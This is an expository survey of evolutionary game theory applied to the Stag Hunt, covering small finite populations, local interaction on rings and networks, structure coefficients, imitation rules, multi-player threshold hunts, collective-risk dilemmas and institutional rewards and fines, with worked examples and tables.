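*Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (Kehagias, 2025) avoids such approximations by listing every possible state of a small population. With 15 players and three strategies there are 136 states, and a computer can calculate the chance of moving between any two. One of the games is a repeated Stag Hunt with a = 10, b = 1, c = 8 and d = 5. The three strategies are always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Players revise their strategies one at a time, without mutation. Hare is risk-dominant in a single round, with an invasion barrier of two thirds.

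Kehagias compares several updating rules that differ in what players observe and how strongly they respond. Under the rule Kehagias calls best response, the revising player copies whoever has earned the most. Under Kehagias's version of pairwise comparison, the player compares the total earnings of each strategy's users, so a strategy can look successful simply because many people use it.

The two rules can move the same population in opposite directions. Suppose that ten players always cooperate and five always defect. In each round, a cooperator earns 95 from 14 games and a defector earns 100, so cooperators switch to defection under best response. But the ten cooperators together earn 950 and the five defectors 500, so defectors switch to cooperation when players compare totals. Under best response, cooperation spreads only if at least 11 of the 15 players cooperate, while nine are enough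 when players compare totals.

Tit-for-tat changes the requirement much more. If each game lasts at least 12 rounds, two tit-for-tat players among 13 defectors earn more than any defector, because they gain more from each other than they lose to the defectors in the first round. Tit-for-tat then spreads under best-response dynamics.

Kehagias also varied a, the payoff for mutual cooperation, under best response. When a is 8.5, a single defector among 14 unconditional cooperators earns more than they do, which is another case of spite. When a is 11, cooperation can spread from ten players.

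## Coordination among neighbours and on networks, 1993 to the present

In nearly all the models so far, any hunter may meet or copy any other, but most people deal mainly with a few neighbours, colleagues or friends. Limiting contact can make a population reach its long-run outcome far sooner and, depending on how people learn, can also change that outcome.

### A ring of neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, kept the rare mistakes of Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model but changed who plays whom. N players stand in a circle, and each plays with the r nearest players on either side. From time to time a player revises his strategy and chooses the best reply to his neighbours' current strategies. Weidenholzer (2010) describes the model in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of the research that followed.

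Suppose that r = 1 and h = 2. A hunter with one Stag neighbour and one Hare neighbour earns an average of 2.5 from Stag and 2 from Hare, so he chooses Stag. One mistake can therefore convert a whole ring of hare hunters:

- **H H H S H H H.** The mutant has no Stag neighbour and will go back to Hare if he revises first. Each of his neighbours has one, and will switch to Stag if he revises first. If hunters revise one at a time in random order, a neighbour goes before the mutant two times in three.
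- **H H H S S H H.** Each stag hunter now has a Stag neighbour, so neither wants to switch back. The hare hunters on either side of the pair also have one each.
- **H H S S S S H.** Both have joined, and the next two hare hunters now face the same choice.

For h = 3, one Stag neighbour out of two is not enough to make Stag the better choice, and a single hare hunter can convert a ring of stag hunters in the same way. The risk-dominant strategy spreads because it is the better choice for anyone who sees half his neighbours playing it. With r neighbours on each side, r adjacent mutants are always enough to start the spread. Removing the strategy is much harder, because any r + 1 adjacent players who still use it will keep it, and it will spread from them back to the rest. Removal therefore takes at least one mistake for every r + 1 players, so the ring selects the risk-dominant equilibrium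 whenever N is above (r + 1)².

Uniform matching selects the same equilibrium, but the waits differ greatly. For h = 2 and a mistake rate of 0.01, the average wait for enough mistakes to leave all-Hare is as follows:

| Number of hunters | Mistakes needed, uniform matching | Average wait, in periods | Mistakes needed, ring with two neighbours | Average wait, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 320,000 | 1 | 10 |
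| 51 | 20 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 2.5 |
| 101 | 40 | 10⁵² | 1 | 1.6 |

(The table counts ties in favour of Stag and assumes that everyone adjusts at once under uniform matching. On the ring, some mutants switch back before a neighbour joins them.)

The wait is shorter on a larger ring because more hunters can make the first mistake. If the hunters at the edges of a cluster revise in every period, the cluster covers a ring of 101 hunters in about 50 more periods. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large populations with uniform matching, whereas evolutionary forces may determine it when people interact with a few neighbours. The neighbourhoods have to be small, because with ten neighbours on each side the spread may need mistakes by up to ten adjacent hunters. At this mistake rate, ten particular hunters all make a mistake in the same period only once in 10²⁰ periods.

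The ring also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection that mistake rates may differ between states. Suppose that h = 3 and that hunters make mistakes with probability ε at all-Hare but only ε² at all-Stag. Under uniform matching, this difference is large enough for all-Stag to win. But on a ring of 101 hunters with two neighbours each, leaving all-Stag takes one mistake, with a probability of order ε², while leaving all-Hare takes at least 51 mistakes, so all-Hare wins. Weidenholzer credits this argument to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, who found that in large enough populations a strategy that spreads by contagion wins almost regardless of how mistakes occur.

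On a square grid where everyone has four neighbours, contagion can stall. For h = 2, a hare hunter needs two Stag neighbours before he switches. A square block of four stag hunters persists because each has two Stag neighbours, but every hare hunter beside it has only one and stays with Hare. If one of those hare hunters switches by mistake, the hare hunter next to him along the edge of the block has two Stag neighbours and also switches, until that row is all Stag. Stag advances through occasional single mistakes, and Ellison showed in 2000 that the wait is at most of order 1/ε², whatever the size of the grid.

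Blume's *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993) showed that neighbours who revise in random order can come to coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy through best replies alone, without any mistakes. According to Weidenholzer, this happens from most starting arrangements, but not all.

Rings and uniform matching select the same long-run outcome when the game has two strategies, but they can select different outcomes when it has three. In a three-strategy game devised by Young, uniform matching selects one strategy and a ring where each player has two neighbours selects another.

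### Copying a neighbour

A hunter who chooses a best reply works out what he would earn himself, while one who copies looks at what others are earning, which may be more than he could earn in his own position. On a network, copying can therefore favour Stag even where Hare is risk-dominant.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, placed the population on a network in which each individual plays with its neighbours. Under their main rule, death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Like the Moran process, this rule can also describe imitation, with individuals copying their neighbours.

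The ring with two neighbours shows how this works. The descendants of one stag hunter form an unbroken cluster, so only its two borders can move. Payoffs matter in two cases:

- The hare hunter just outside the cluster dies. The stag hunter at the edge, who has one Stag partner and earns 2.5, competes with a hare hunter who earns h.
- The stag hunter at the edge dies. The stag hunter behind him, who has two Stag partners and earns 5, competes with a hare hunter who earns h.

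Under weak selection, a payoff advantage shifts the odds in both contests in proportion to its size. The border therefore tends to advance if h is less than 3.75, the average of 2.5 and 5. For h = 3, the cluster of stag hunters tends to grow.

A best-responding hare hunter at the same border would keep hunting hare, because he would earn 3 that way and only 2.5 by hunting stag. Under death-birth updating, half of the contests to fill an empty place at the border involve a stag hunter from inside the cluster, who earns 5. The individual who fills the place will earn less than that, but the contest depends on the payoff of his parent or model.

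The calculation relies on weak selection. With the Moran process's fitness formula and w = 0.5, the limit falls from 3.75 to 3.58. If the fitter competitor always won, a border with h = 3 would not move, because Hare would win every contest of the first kind and Stag every contest of the second.

### The structure coefficient

Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that, under weak selection, one number describes the effect of a network on which strategy is more common. Their argument is short. When selection is weak, payoffs change Stag's average share by an amount that is linear in a, b, c and d. Stag is therefore more common than Hare if

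m₁a + m₂b > m₃c + m₄d,

where the four multipliers depend on the network, the updating rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. If the rule treats the strategies alike, exchanging their names cannot change the result, so m₁ must equal m₄ and m₂ must equal m₃. Dividing by m₂ gives

σa + b > c + σd.

The number σ is the structure coefficient. (Dividing by m₂ assumes that it is positive, meaning that Stag does not suffer when b rises.) If σ is 1, the condition is risk dominance. If σ is above 1, the payoffs from meeting one's own kind count for more, as they should if similar players tend to be neighbours. In the running example, Stag is more common if

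h < 5σ/(1 + σ).

A well-mixed population has σ = (N − 2)/N, or 1 − 2/N, which reproduces the condition that Kandori, Mailath and Rob found.

For a large network in which everyone has k neighbours, death-birth updating with rare mutations gives

σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1).

Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied an imitation rule in which the person who is revising may keep his own strategy, with a probability that rises with his own payoff. This weakens the effect, because a hare hunter at the border is often earning more than the stag hunters beside him. In large networks, Stag is more common than Hare if a hare is worth less than these amounts:

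| Number of neighbours, k | σ under death-birth updating | Limit on h, death-birth | Limit on h, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 3.13 | 2.92 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.75 | 2.71 |
| Everyone | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

For h = 3, a network with three or four neighbours each thus favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium under death-birth updating, though a well-mixed population would favour the risk-dominant one. The network must also be large enough. Tarnita and colleagues give the value for a network of N players as

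σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N].

When h = 3, selection favours Stag only if σ is above 1.5. This requires at least six hunters on a ring, where each has two neighbours, more than 12 hunters if each has three neighbours, and more than 32 if each has four. No population is large enough if each hunter has five or more neighbours.

Clustering causes this by making stag hunters each other's partners even when they are rare. When a stag hunter and a hare hunter compete for an empty place, each has k − 1 other neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that, on average, the stag hunter has one more Stag neighbour among them than the hare hunter has. The invasion barrier falls as a result. From their equations, Stag's share tends to rise in the running example if

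5(k + 1)[1 + (k − 2)x] > k²h.

With three neighbours, the barrier for h = 3 is 35 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in a well-mixed population. For h = 2 there is no barrier, so stag hunters tend to gain from the start.

The thresholds of one half and one third still apply, with the new barrier in place of h/5. A single stag hunter has a better chance than a neutral mutant if the new barrier is below one third, which means

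h < 5(k + 1)²/(3k²).

With three neighbours the limit is 2.96, so a lone stag hunter's fixation probability is above the neutral benchmark for h = 2 but just below it for h = 3. As the number of neighbours k grows, the limit falls towards 5/3, the value from the original one-third law.

For networks other than the ring, Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that keeps track of neighbouring pairs and ignores larger groups. They tested it on a simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, where it implies that selection favours cooperation if the benefit to the partner is more than k times the cost. They ran a million simulations for each setting, with 100 or 500 individuals and w = 0.01, on rings, lattices and several kinds of random network. The results agreed well with the rule, especially in the larger populations.

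### The order of birth and death

The advantage of clustering nearly disappears under birth-death updating, which is the Moran process except that the offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. In a well-mixed population, birth-death and death-birth updating give almost the same results.

On the ring, the border of a cluster now moves only if the stag hunter at the edge or the hare hunter next to him reproduces. The stag hunter earns 2.5 and the hare hunter earns h, so Stag tends to spread only if h is below 2.5. The more successful stag hunters inside the cluster can replace only other stag hunters. On other networks, the stag hunter at the border still has one more Stag neighbour than the hare hunter among their other k − 1 neighbours, but the hare hunter also has the stag hunter as a neighbour, so both have the same number of Stag neighbours. Hauert and Miękisz found a similar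 disadvantage for Stag when rivals always play each other.

For birth-death updating on regular networks, σ is (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed population. The network still gives a lone stag hunter some benefit compared with a neutral mutant. Ohtsuki and colleagues' condition becomes h < 5(k + 1)/(3k), so with three neighbours the limit is 2.22, higher than the well-mixed 1.67 but lower than the 2.96 of death-birth updating. A lone hare hunter also benefits from the network, so the comparison between the two strategies does not change.

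Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found this dependence troubling because natural populations do not alternate strictly between one birth and one death. Theorists adopted the strict order only to simplify the mathematics. Zukewich and colleagues proposed a rule that mixes birth-death and death-birth updating.

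Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, compared four rules, because payoffs may affect either who is born or who dies. Clustering helps if payoffs affect the second event in each step, when neighbours compete with each other, but not if they affect only the first, when the whole population competes. In human learning, clustering should therefore help if people first decide to revise and then look for a successful neighbour, but not if successful people impose their strategy on whoever is nearby. The first seems the more natural description of imitation, but clustering has a smaller effect if people also take their own success into account, as the table above shows.

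### Uneven networks

The formula for regular networks can fail badly when some people have far more neighbours than others. In a star, one individual is at the centre and everyone else is connected only to him. The average number of neighbours is close to two, as on a ring, but Tarnita and colleagues proved that σ is 1 under death-birth updating, so the limit on h is 2.5 instead of 3.75. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reports that the formula seems to work for random networks with the average number of neighbours, as long as the number does not vary too much between individuals.

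Birth-death updating can even make an uneven network worse for Stag than a well-mixed population. In simulations of one random network of ten individuals averaging two neighbours each, Tarnita and colleagues estimated σ at 1.64 under death-birth updating and 0.56 under birth-death. The corresponding limits on h are about 3.1 and 1.8, compared with 2.2 for a well-mixed population of ten. More frequent mutation also lowers σ on a ring of five under death-birth updating, from 1.4 when mutations are rare to 1.27 when one offspring in five picks a strategy at random.

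Mathematicians can now determine which strategy weak selection favours on any network by tracing lines of descent back until they meet. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) used this approach to compute σ for 1.3 million random networks.

Allen and colleagues obtained a simpler result for networks whose members all spend the same total time with others but may divide it unequally. They define an individual's effective number of neighbours as one divided by the probability that he picks the same partner in two random draws. For example, a hunter with ten partners might spend half his time with one and divide the rest equally among the other nine. His probability of picking the same partner twice is then 0.278, so his effective number of neighbours is 3.6.

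If everyone is like this, a large network behaves as if each member had 3.6 neighbours, and the limit on h under death-birth updating is 3.19, compared with 2.75 for ten equally important partners. For h = 3, a few close relationships can therefore tip selection towards Stag, even if people also have many casual ones. When members of the network differ, the effective number of neighbours is an average that gives most weight to small numbers. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, half the population forms a ring and the other half mixes completely, with only weak connections between the halves. As the population grows, the ordinary average number of neighbours rises without limit, but the effective number approaches four.

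All these values of σ hold only under weak selection. Allen and colleagues note that, without it, predicting the outcome of a game on an arbitrary network is "PSPACE-complete", meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Even under weak selection, *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) points out that σ covers only a strategy's average frequency and not, for example, how long the population stays in each state.

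### Copying the most successful person in sight

In another group of models, imitation is as deterministic as best reply is in Ellison's model. Apart from rare mistakes, a player always copies the highest earner he can see. The models' results do not require weak selection, and they depend on how far players can see.

On a ring where each player has two neighbours, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer found in 2006 that the risk-dominant strategy still wins. For h = 3, the middle member of a cluster of three stag hunters earns 5, but the hare hunters outside see only the edge members, who earn 2.5, so the cluster survives without growing. Hare hunting starts more easily, because a single hare hunter among stag hunters earns 3 while his neighbours earn 2.5, which gives him no reason to change. Further single mistakes can then enlarge his group.

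With two neighbours on each side, the outcome reverses. In a cluster of four stag hunters, the two in the middle each have three Stag partners out of four and earn 3.75. The hare hunter just outside the cluster can see one of them, so he copies Stag, and the cluster grows until it fills the ring. All-Stag is then the long-run outcome if there are more than 16 hunters. In general, a cluster of 2r stag hunters grows if

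5(2r − 1)/(2r) > h.

For h = 4, this requires three neighbours on each side. For any h below 5, all-Stag wins if neighbourhoods are large enough and the population is larger than 4r². But under death-birth updating with weak selection, larger neighbourhoods made Stag less likely to win.

The population condition is stricter than necessary. *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (2021) reports more than 100,000 simulations of this model, run for limited times and with mistakes that were not vanishingly rare. The payoff-dominant equilibrium also prevailed in many populations smaller than the condition requires, and became less common only gradually as populations fell further short of the required size.

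Letting players see slightly further can have the same effect as giving them more partners. In a 2008 model by Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer, players see the earnings of some people they don't play with. On the ring with two neighbours, a hare hunter beside a cluster of three stag hunters can then see the middle one earning 5, the highest payoff in the game, so he switches to Stag whatever h is. All-Stag is the only stochastically stable state if there are more than nine hunters. Weidenholzer describes an extension to arbitrary networks, where the result holds if information reaches beyond each player's partners and the network contains more separate neighbourhoods than its smallest neighbourhood has players.

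Khan (2013), in *Coordination under global random interaction and local imitation*, studied the opposite case, in which people meet partners from the whole population but see only their acquaintances' earnings. Khan's examples include randomly paired workers choosing how hard to work and people deciding whether to be punctual. As in Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, two stag hunters who meet earn 5, and their acquaintances copy them. In a connected network of at least six people, All-Stag is always stochastically stable, even if Hare is risk-dominant. All-Hare may also be stochastically stable, because some people see only the successes of hare hunters. Khan proved that All-Hare cannot be stochastically stable if everyone sees at least four others, or if everyone sees the same number.

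### Choosing one's neighbours

In the models so far, a stag hunter with hare-hunting neighbours can only stay with them or change strategy. If he can leave, all-Stag may win even when players choose best replies. Weidenholzer describes a model by Ely in which players can live on either of two islands, and those who revise choose both a strategy and an island. Suppose everyone hunts hare on one island and h = 3. One hunter moves to the empty island by mistake and takes up Stag. The next hunter to revise can earn 5 by joining him, and eventually everyone follows. To undo this, 40 per cent of the population would have to switch to Hare by mistake.

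Limits on movement can leave people on one island playing Stag and people on the other playing Hare. Anwar assumed that each island can hold only a certain number of people. For h = 3, this split is the long-run outcome if an island has room for more than 60 per cent of the whole population. If it has less room, everyone on both islands ends up playing Hare.

Goyal and Vega-Redondo let players choose their partners individually and pay a cost for each connection. In a simplified version that Weidenholzer analyses, a player earns the total from all the connections he pays for. Suppose that h = 3, half of a large population plays each strategy, and a connection costs κ, with κ below 3. A hare hunter gains from connecting to anyone and earns 3 − κ from each member of the population. A stag hunter connects only to other stag hunters, so he earns 5 − κ from half as many people. He does better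 if

(5 − κ)/2 > 3 − κ,

which means that κ must be above 1. All-Stag therefore wins if connections are expensive, and all-Hare wins if they are cheap. Cheap connections favour Hare because a hare hunter can profit from large numbers of partners of either type. Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that Stag can also win when connections are cheap, provided that each player may have only a few of them and so has to choose his partners carefully.

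## Stag Hunts in groups of more than two, 2009 to the present

Rousseau's deer hunters worked as a group, but the models so far split them into pairs. Many real hunts need more than two participants, though not always the whole group. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, give the example of lionesses in Namibia's Etosha National Park. Two attack a group of prey from the sides and drive it towards one or two others waiting in the centre. The hunt needs at least three lionesses and works better with four. Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021), in *Dying to cooperate*, describe a human case from Lamalera in Indonesia, where fishermen can hunt sperm whales together or catch small fish alone. Whaling brings in more per person, but a fisherman has almost no chance of catching a whale by himself.

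### A minimum number of hunters

Suppose that hunters form random groups of G, drawn from a population of N. A stag hunt succeeds if at least M members of the group take part. Each stag hunter gives up a hare worth h and, if the hunt succeeds, adds 5 to the catch. The whole group then shares the catch equally, including those who hunted hare. If j members hunt stag, the payoffs are

- 5j/G for Stag and h + 5j/G for Hare, if j is at least M,
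- 0 for Stag and h for Hare, if j is less than M.

When G = M = 2, this game is the running example. Pacheco and colleagues write the same game as contributions to a public good. Each cooperator pays a cost, and if there are enough cooperators, the group multiplies the total by F and shares it equally. With a cost of h and F = 5/h, each payoff in their version is h lower than the one here.

The threshold M determines the type of game. Spiller and Bolle (2017), in *Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games*, use the name Stag Hunt only when everyone must contribute (M = G). When M = 1, the game is a Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one contributor is enough and each player would prefer someone else to contribute.

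Within any mixed group, hare hunters earn h more than stag hunters. A hunter may still gain by joining, depending on how many others in his group already hunt stag:

- With fewer than M − 1 others, the hunt fails anyway, and he loses h.
- With exactly M − 1 others, he makes the hunt succeed. He gains 5M/G and loses h.
- With M or more others, the hunt succeeds without him. He raises his own share by 5/G and loses h.

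In an infinite population, Stag's average advantage is therefore

(5/G) × [P(M or more others) + M × P(exactly M − 1 others)] − h,

where the probabilities P depend on the share x of stag hunters in the population. Pacheco and colleagues proved that the square bracket rises until x = M/G and then falls. Stag and Hare can thus earn the same at two different values of x, and if M is less than G there are three main cases:

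- If h is high, Hare always earns more, and the population ends at all-Hare.
- If h is below 5/G, a hunter's own contribution repays him even when the others don't need it. There is one barrier, with all-Hare below it and all-Stag above it, as in the two-person game.
- In between, there is a barrier with a stable mixture above it. A population that starts above the barrier moves to the mixture, even if it starts with more stag hunters than the mixture contains.

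If M = G, the mixture cannot occur, because one deserter ruins the hunt for himself as well.

### Three hunters, two needed

The smallest game with a stable mixture has three players and a threshold of two. Pacheco and colleagues compare it to three people in a boat that needs two rowers. For hunters, the payoffs are as follows:

| Others hunting stag | Payoff from Stag | Payoff from Hare | Stag's advantage, h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 |
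|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | h | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | 3.33 | h | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5 | h + 3.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 |

The chance of one other stag hunter is 2x(1 − x), and the chance of two is x². Averaging over the three rows gives Stag an advantage of

20x/3 − 5x² − h.

Each of the three values of h in the running example falls into a different case. For h = 1, the only barrier is at 17 per cent, and a population above it goes to all-Stag. For h = 2, the barrier is at 46 per cent and the stable mixture has 88 per cent stag hunters. Everyone in the mixture earns an average of 4.57, less than the 5 they would earn at all-Stag, but a hunter in a group with two stag hunters still does better by catching a hare. For h = 3, Hare always earns more. A hunter gains 0.33 by joining when that makes the hunt succeed, but this happens too rarely for Stag to earn more on average.

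If all three hunters are needed, Stag's advantage is 5x² − h, and the barriers for the three values of h are 45, 63 and 77 per cent, compared with 20, 40 and 60 per cent in pairs. If all ten hunters in a group of ten are needed, the barriers rise to 84, 90 and 94 per cent. A lower threshold makes cooperation easier to start, but if h is above 5/G, it also tempts some hunters to leave the work to others.

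A group may also face several thresholds, each with a larger prize than the last. Ibbotson and colleagues describe a model in which cooperation rises to meet the next threshold if it is within reach, but falls if it is not, because the extra effort would then bring nothing.

### When the group is a large part of the population

In a finite population, hare hunters meet slightly more stag hunters than stag hunters do, because players cannot be grouped with themselves. This is also true in the two-player game, but the difference matters more when the group is a large part of the population.

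The effect is easiest to calculate without a threshold, when any number of contributors produces something. Stag's advantage is then

(5/G) × (N − G)/(N − 1) − h,

whatever the number of stag hunters. In an example by Pacheco and colleagues, groups have ten members and F is 12, so each contributor gets back 1.2 times his cost from his own contribution. Contributing always pays better in an infinite population. In a finite one, it pays better only if there are more than 55 players. With exactly 55 the two strategies tie, and with fewer it pays better not to contribute.

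If the group is the whole population (N = G), everyone receives the same share of the catch and the hare hunters also have their hares, so selection favours Hare at every threshold, however little a hare is worth. Suppose there are three hunters, two are needed for a successful stag hunt, and h = 1. The two who hunt stag earn 3.33 each, and the third, who hunts hare, earns 4.33. If one of the stag hunters switches to hare, the hunt fails and his payoff falls to 1, which is still more than the 0 that the remaining stag hunter gets. This is another example of Schaffer's spite, and it reverses the direction of selection in a population that would be above the barrier if it were infinite.

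As the population grows, the equilibria of the infinite model appear one after another. For groups of three that need two stag hunters, Stag earns more than Hare in these ranges:

| Population size, N | Number of stag hunters, h = 1 | Number of stag hunters, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | None |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | None |
| 7 | 3 to 6 | None |
| 17 | 4 to 16 | 11 |
| 20 | 5 to 19 | 12 to 14 |
| 100 | 19 to 99 | 48 to 85 |
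| Infinite | Above 17% | 46% to 88% |

For h = 1, the population of five has a stable mixture that the infinite population lacks. When four hunt stag, the one hare hunter earns more than they do. In populations of seven or more, Stag keeps its advantage until everyone hunts stag. For h = 2, selection favours Hare in every mixed population of fewer than 17 hunters.

Pacheco and colleagues modelled groups of ten that need five contributors to produce any benefit, with contributions multiplied by a factor F. When F = 12, contributors are always worse off than non-contributors in a population of ten. In a population of 20, they do better only when they make up about half of it. In a population of 40, there is a single barrier, a share of contributors above which selection favours contributing. When F = 8, a large enough population has both a barrier and a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors.

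These ranges give the direction of selection, not the final outcome, because without mutation a stable mixture only delays the loss of one strategy. With h = 2 and pairwise comparison at β = 1, the population of 100 ends up all-Stag about 98 per cent of the time if it starts with 85 stag hunters. Chance has to overcome only weak selection to remove the last 15 hare hunters, but it would have to move the population a long way to reach the barrier on the other side. Chalub and Souza found that even in large populations under weak selection, the outcome of a game with two interior equilibria can differ greatly from the replicator equation's prediction.

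### The one-third law for larger groups

In 2009, Kurokawa and Ihara extended the two-player conditions for a takeover to groups of any size. In *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* (2010), Gokhale and Traulsen derived these multiplayer conditions for a broad class of processes and gave the corrections for small populations.

Let D₀ be Stag's payoff advantage when nobody else in the group hunts stag, D₁ its advantage when one other does, and so on up to D with subscript G − 1. In a large population under weak selection, a lone stag hunter is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if

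G × D₀ + (G − 1) × D₁ + … + 1 × (the last D) > 0.

For pairs, this condition is 2(b − d) + (a − c) > 0, the original one-third law. The weights are again larger for the early stages of an invasion.

For three hunters with a threshold of two, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. With h = 1, the sum is −3 + 4.67 + 0.67 = 2.33, so selection favours the takeover. With h = 2 it is −3.67. The sum changes sign at h = 25/18, or 1.39. Gokhale and Traulsen's condition for small populations gives

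h < 25(N − 3)/(18(N − 1)),

so for h = 1 the population must have at least nine hunters.

For a comparison of the two takeovers, all the weights are equal. In a large population, a lone stag hunter has a better chance than a lone hare hunter if D₀ + D₁ + … is positive, which is the many-player version of risk dominance. With Gokhale and Traulsen's exponential fitness function, this holds at any strength of selection. In the hunting game, the condition becomes

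h < 5/G

for every threshold M. With a high threshold, the hunter who completes the team gains a large share at once. With a low one, that gain is smaller, but each later hunter also gains something, and the total is the same. The threshold does affect a lone stag hunter's chance compared with a neutral mutant, because it determines how early the gains come:

| Group | A lone stag hunter does better than a neutral mutant if h is below | Stag is more likely to take over than Hare if h is below |
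|---|---|---|
| Two hunters, both needed | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| Three hunters, two needed | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Three hunters, all needed | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Ten hunters, five needed | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Ten hunters, all needed | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Larger groups therefore favour Stag less in this model, where each hunter adds 5 to the catch however many take part.

For pairs, the invasion barrier x* is enough to determine whether a lone stag hunter is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over the population (x* below one third) and whether Stag is more likely to replace Hare than the reverse (x* below one half). In larger groups, two games with the same barrier can give different answers. If a group of three needs two stag hunters, a lone stag hunter has better than neutral chances when the barrier is below 26 per cent. If it needs all three, the barrier only has to be below 41 per cent. Selection against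 Stag below the barrier may be weak in one game and strong in another, so the answers depend on Stag's payoff advantage over Hare for each possible number of other stag hunters in the group.

The two strategies can also earn the same at more than one mixture. Gokhale and Traulsen show that a group of G can have up to G − 1 such mixtures, alternately stable and unstable. There are at most as many as the number of times Stag's advantage changes sign as the others switch to Stag one by one, but there can be fewer. In the game with three hunters and h = 3, the sign changes twice, but there are no such mixtures.

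When all payoffs are random, games with more than one equilibrium mixture of strategies are uncommon. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) reports that about 14 per cent of random three-player games with two strategies have two such mixtures. A four-player game with three strategies can have up to nine mixtures that contain all three, but only about 24 per cent of random games of this kind had two or more.

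### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In a collective-risk game, the members of a group may all lose their remaining money unless they jointly pay a fixed sum. Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed one as an experiment on climate change. Six players each start with 20 units and can pay 0, 1 or 2 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 60 units, half of the group's total, everyone keeps the rest of their money. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p. People contributed more when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin, which left them worse off than if they had paid nothing.

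Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated how behaviour in the collective-risk dilemma evolves in a finite population. Earlier models gave players a single choice between cooperating and defecting, so they could not show when players would contribute. In the simulations, a strategy specifies how much to contribute in each round, depending on whether the group's account is above or below a certain level. Random groups of six play many games, strategies that earn more become more common, and mutation introduces new ones.

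A simplified version, in which each player can pay only a fair share of 10 units or nothing, is strictly a Stag Hunt if the risk p is above one half. All six players must pay to reach the target, and each then keeps 10. If anyone refuses, those who paid keep an average of 10(1 − p) and those who refused keep 20(1 − p). At a risk of 90 per cent, these averages are 1 and 2, and in an infinite population paying is better on average only if more than 64 per cent of the population pays.

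The full game is not strictly a Stag Hunt, because some players can pay more to make up for others who pay less. If the group reaches exactly 60 units, nobody gains by paying less, as long as no one has paid more than 20p. At a risk of 90 per cent, three players could therefore pay 18 each while the other three pay 2 each. The group has to settle both whether to reach the target and who should pay for it. As in the Stag Hunt, everyone paying nothing is also an equilibrium, since no player can reach the target alone.

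In a simulation with low risk, contributions soon fell to zero, and players kept an average of 90 per cent of their money. In one with high risk, players came to pay about half of their money, and groups reached the target more than 80 per cent of the time. The most common behaviour was to pay nothing in the first five rounds and 2 units in each of the last five. Players who contributed steadily from the start lost out to those who waited and then made up the difference.

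Abou Chakra and Traulsen then varied the conditions. Smaller groups began to contribute at lower levels of risk. Interest on the common account made cooperation less stable, but it led players to pay early if the rate was high enough for a small early payment to replace a larger late one. Uncertainty about the target was more damaging. In one setting, groups reached the target 95 per cent of the time when it was known, 80 per cent when it varied at random, and 50 per cent when it varied more. Some players then paid more than their share and others paid nothing.

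Late contributions therefore do not necessarily mean that a group will fail. But the strategies in these simulations had many generations to adapt to each other, while a group facing a real threat may have only one attempt.

### Rewards and fines

An institution can also change the payoffs. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, studied how it should divide a limited budget between persuading people to make agreements and ensuring that they keep them. In their game, two firms each adopt a high-profit or a low-profit technology, and if they choose the same one they share its market. The game has only two players, and it is not a Stag Hunt because the firms' combined payoff is highest when they choose different technologies.

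Ogbo and colleagues compared two sets of payoffs:

| | Both choose high | High against low | Low against high | Both choose low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Game 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In Game 1, the high-profit technology is better for a firm whatever its rival does, although the two firms together earn 6 if they choose different technologies and only 4 if they both choose the high-profit one. In Game 2, each firm's best choice is the opposite of its rival's.

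Before they choose, the firms can sign an agreement to adopt different technologies and share the proceeds equally, at a joint cost of 1. In Game 1, each then earns 2.5. But a firm that signs, then chooses high and pays no compensation, can earn 4.5, leaving its partner with 0.5. If both choose high after signing, each gets 1.5. Game 1 is thus a Prisoner's Dilemma between two firms that have signed.

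The simulations had 100 firms, eight strategies, rare mutation and pairwise comparison with β = 0.1. When the institution spent its whole budget on compliance, a larger budget improved coordination, and rewarding firms that kept their promises worked better than fining those that broke them. The results were more mixed when part of the budget went to firms simply for signing, although Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards consistently do better. In Game 1, fines usually did better at moderate allocations, though by at most about 0.075 on a scale of coordination from 0 to 1. In Game 2, rewards did better by as much as 0.31, but fines did better by up to 0.11 when the budget was large and about 60 per cent of it went to firms for signing.

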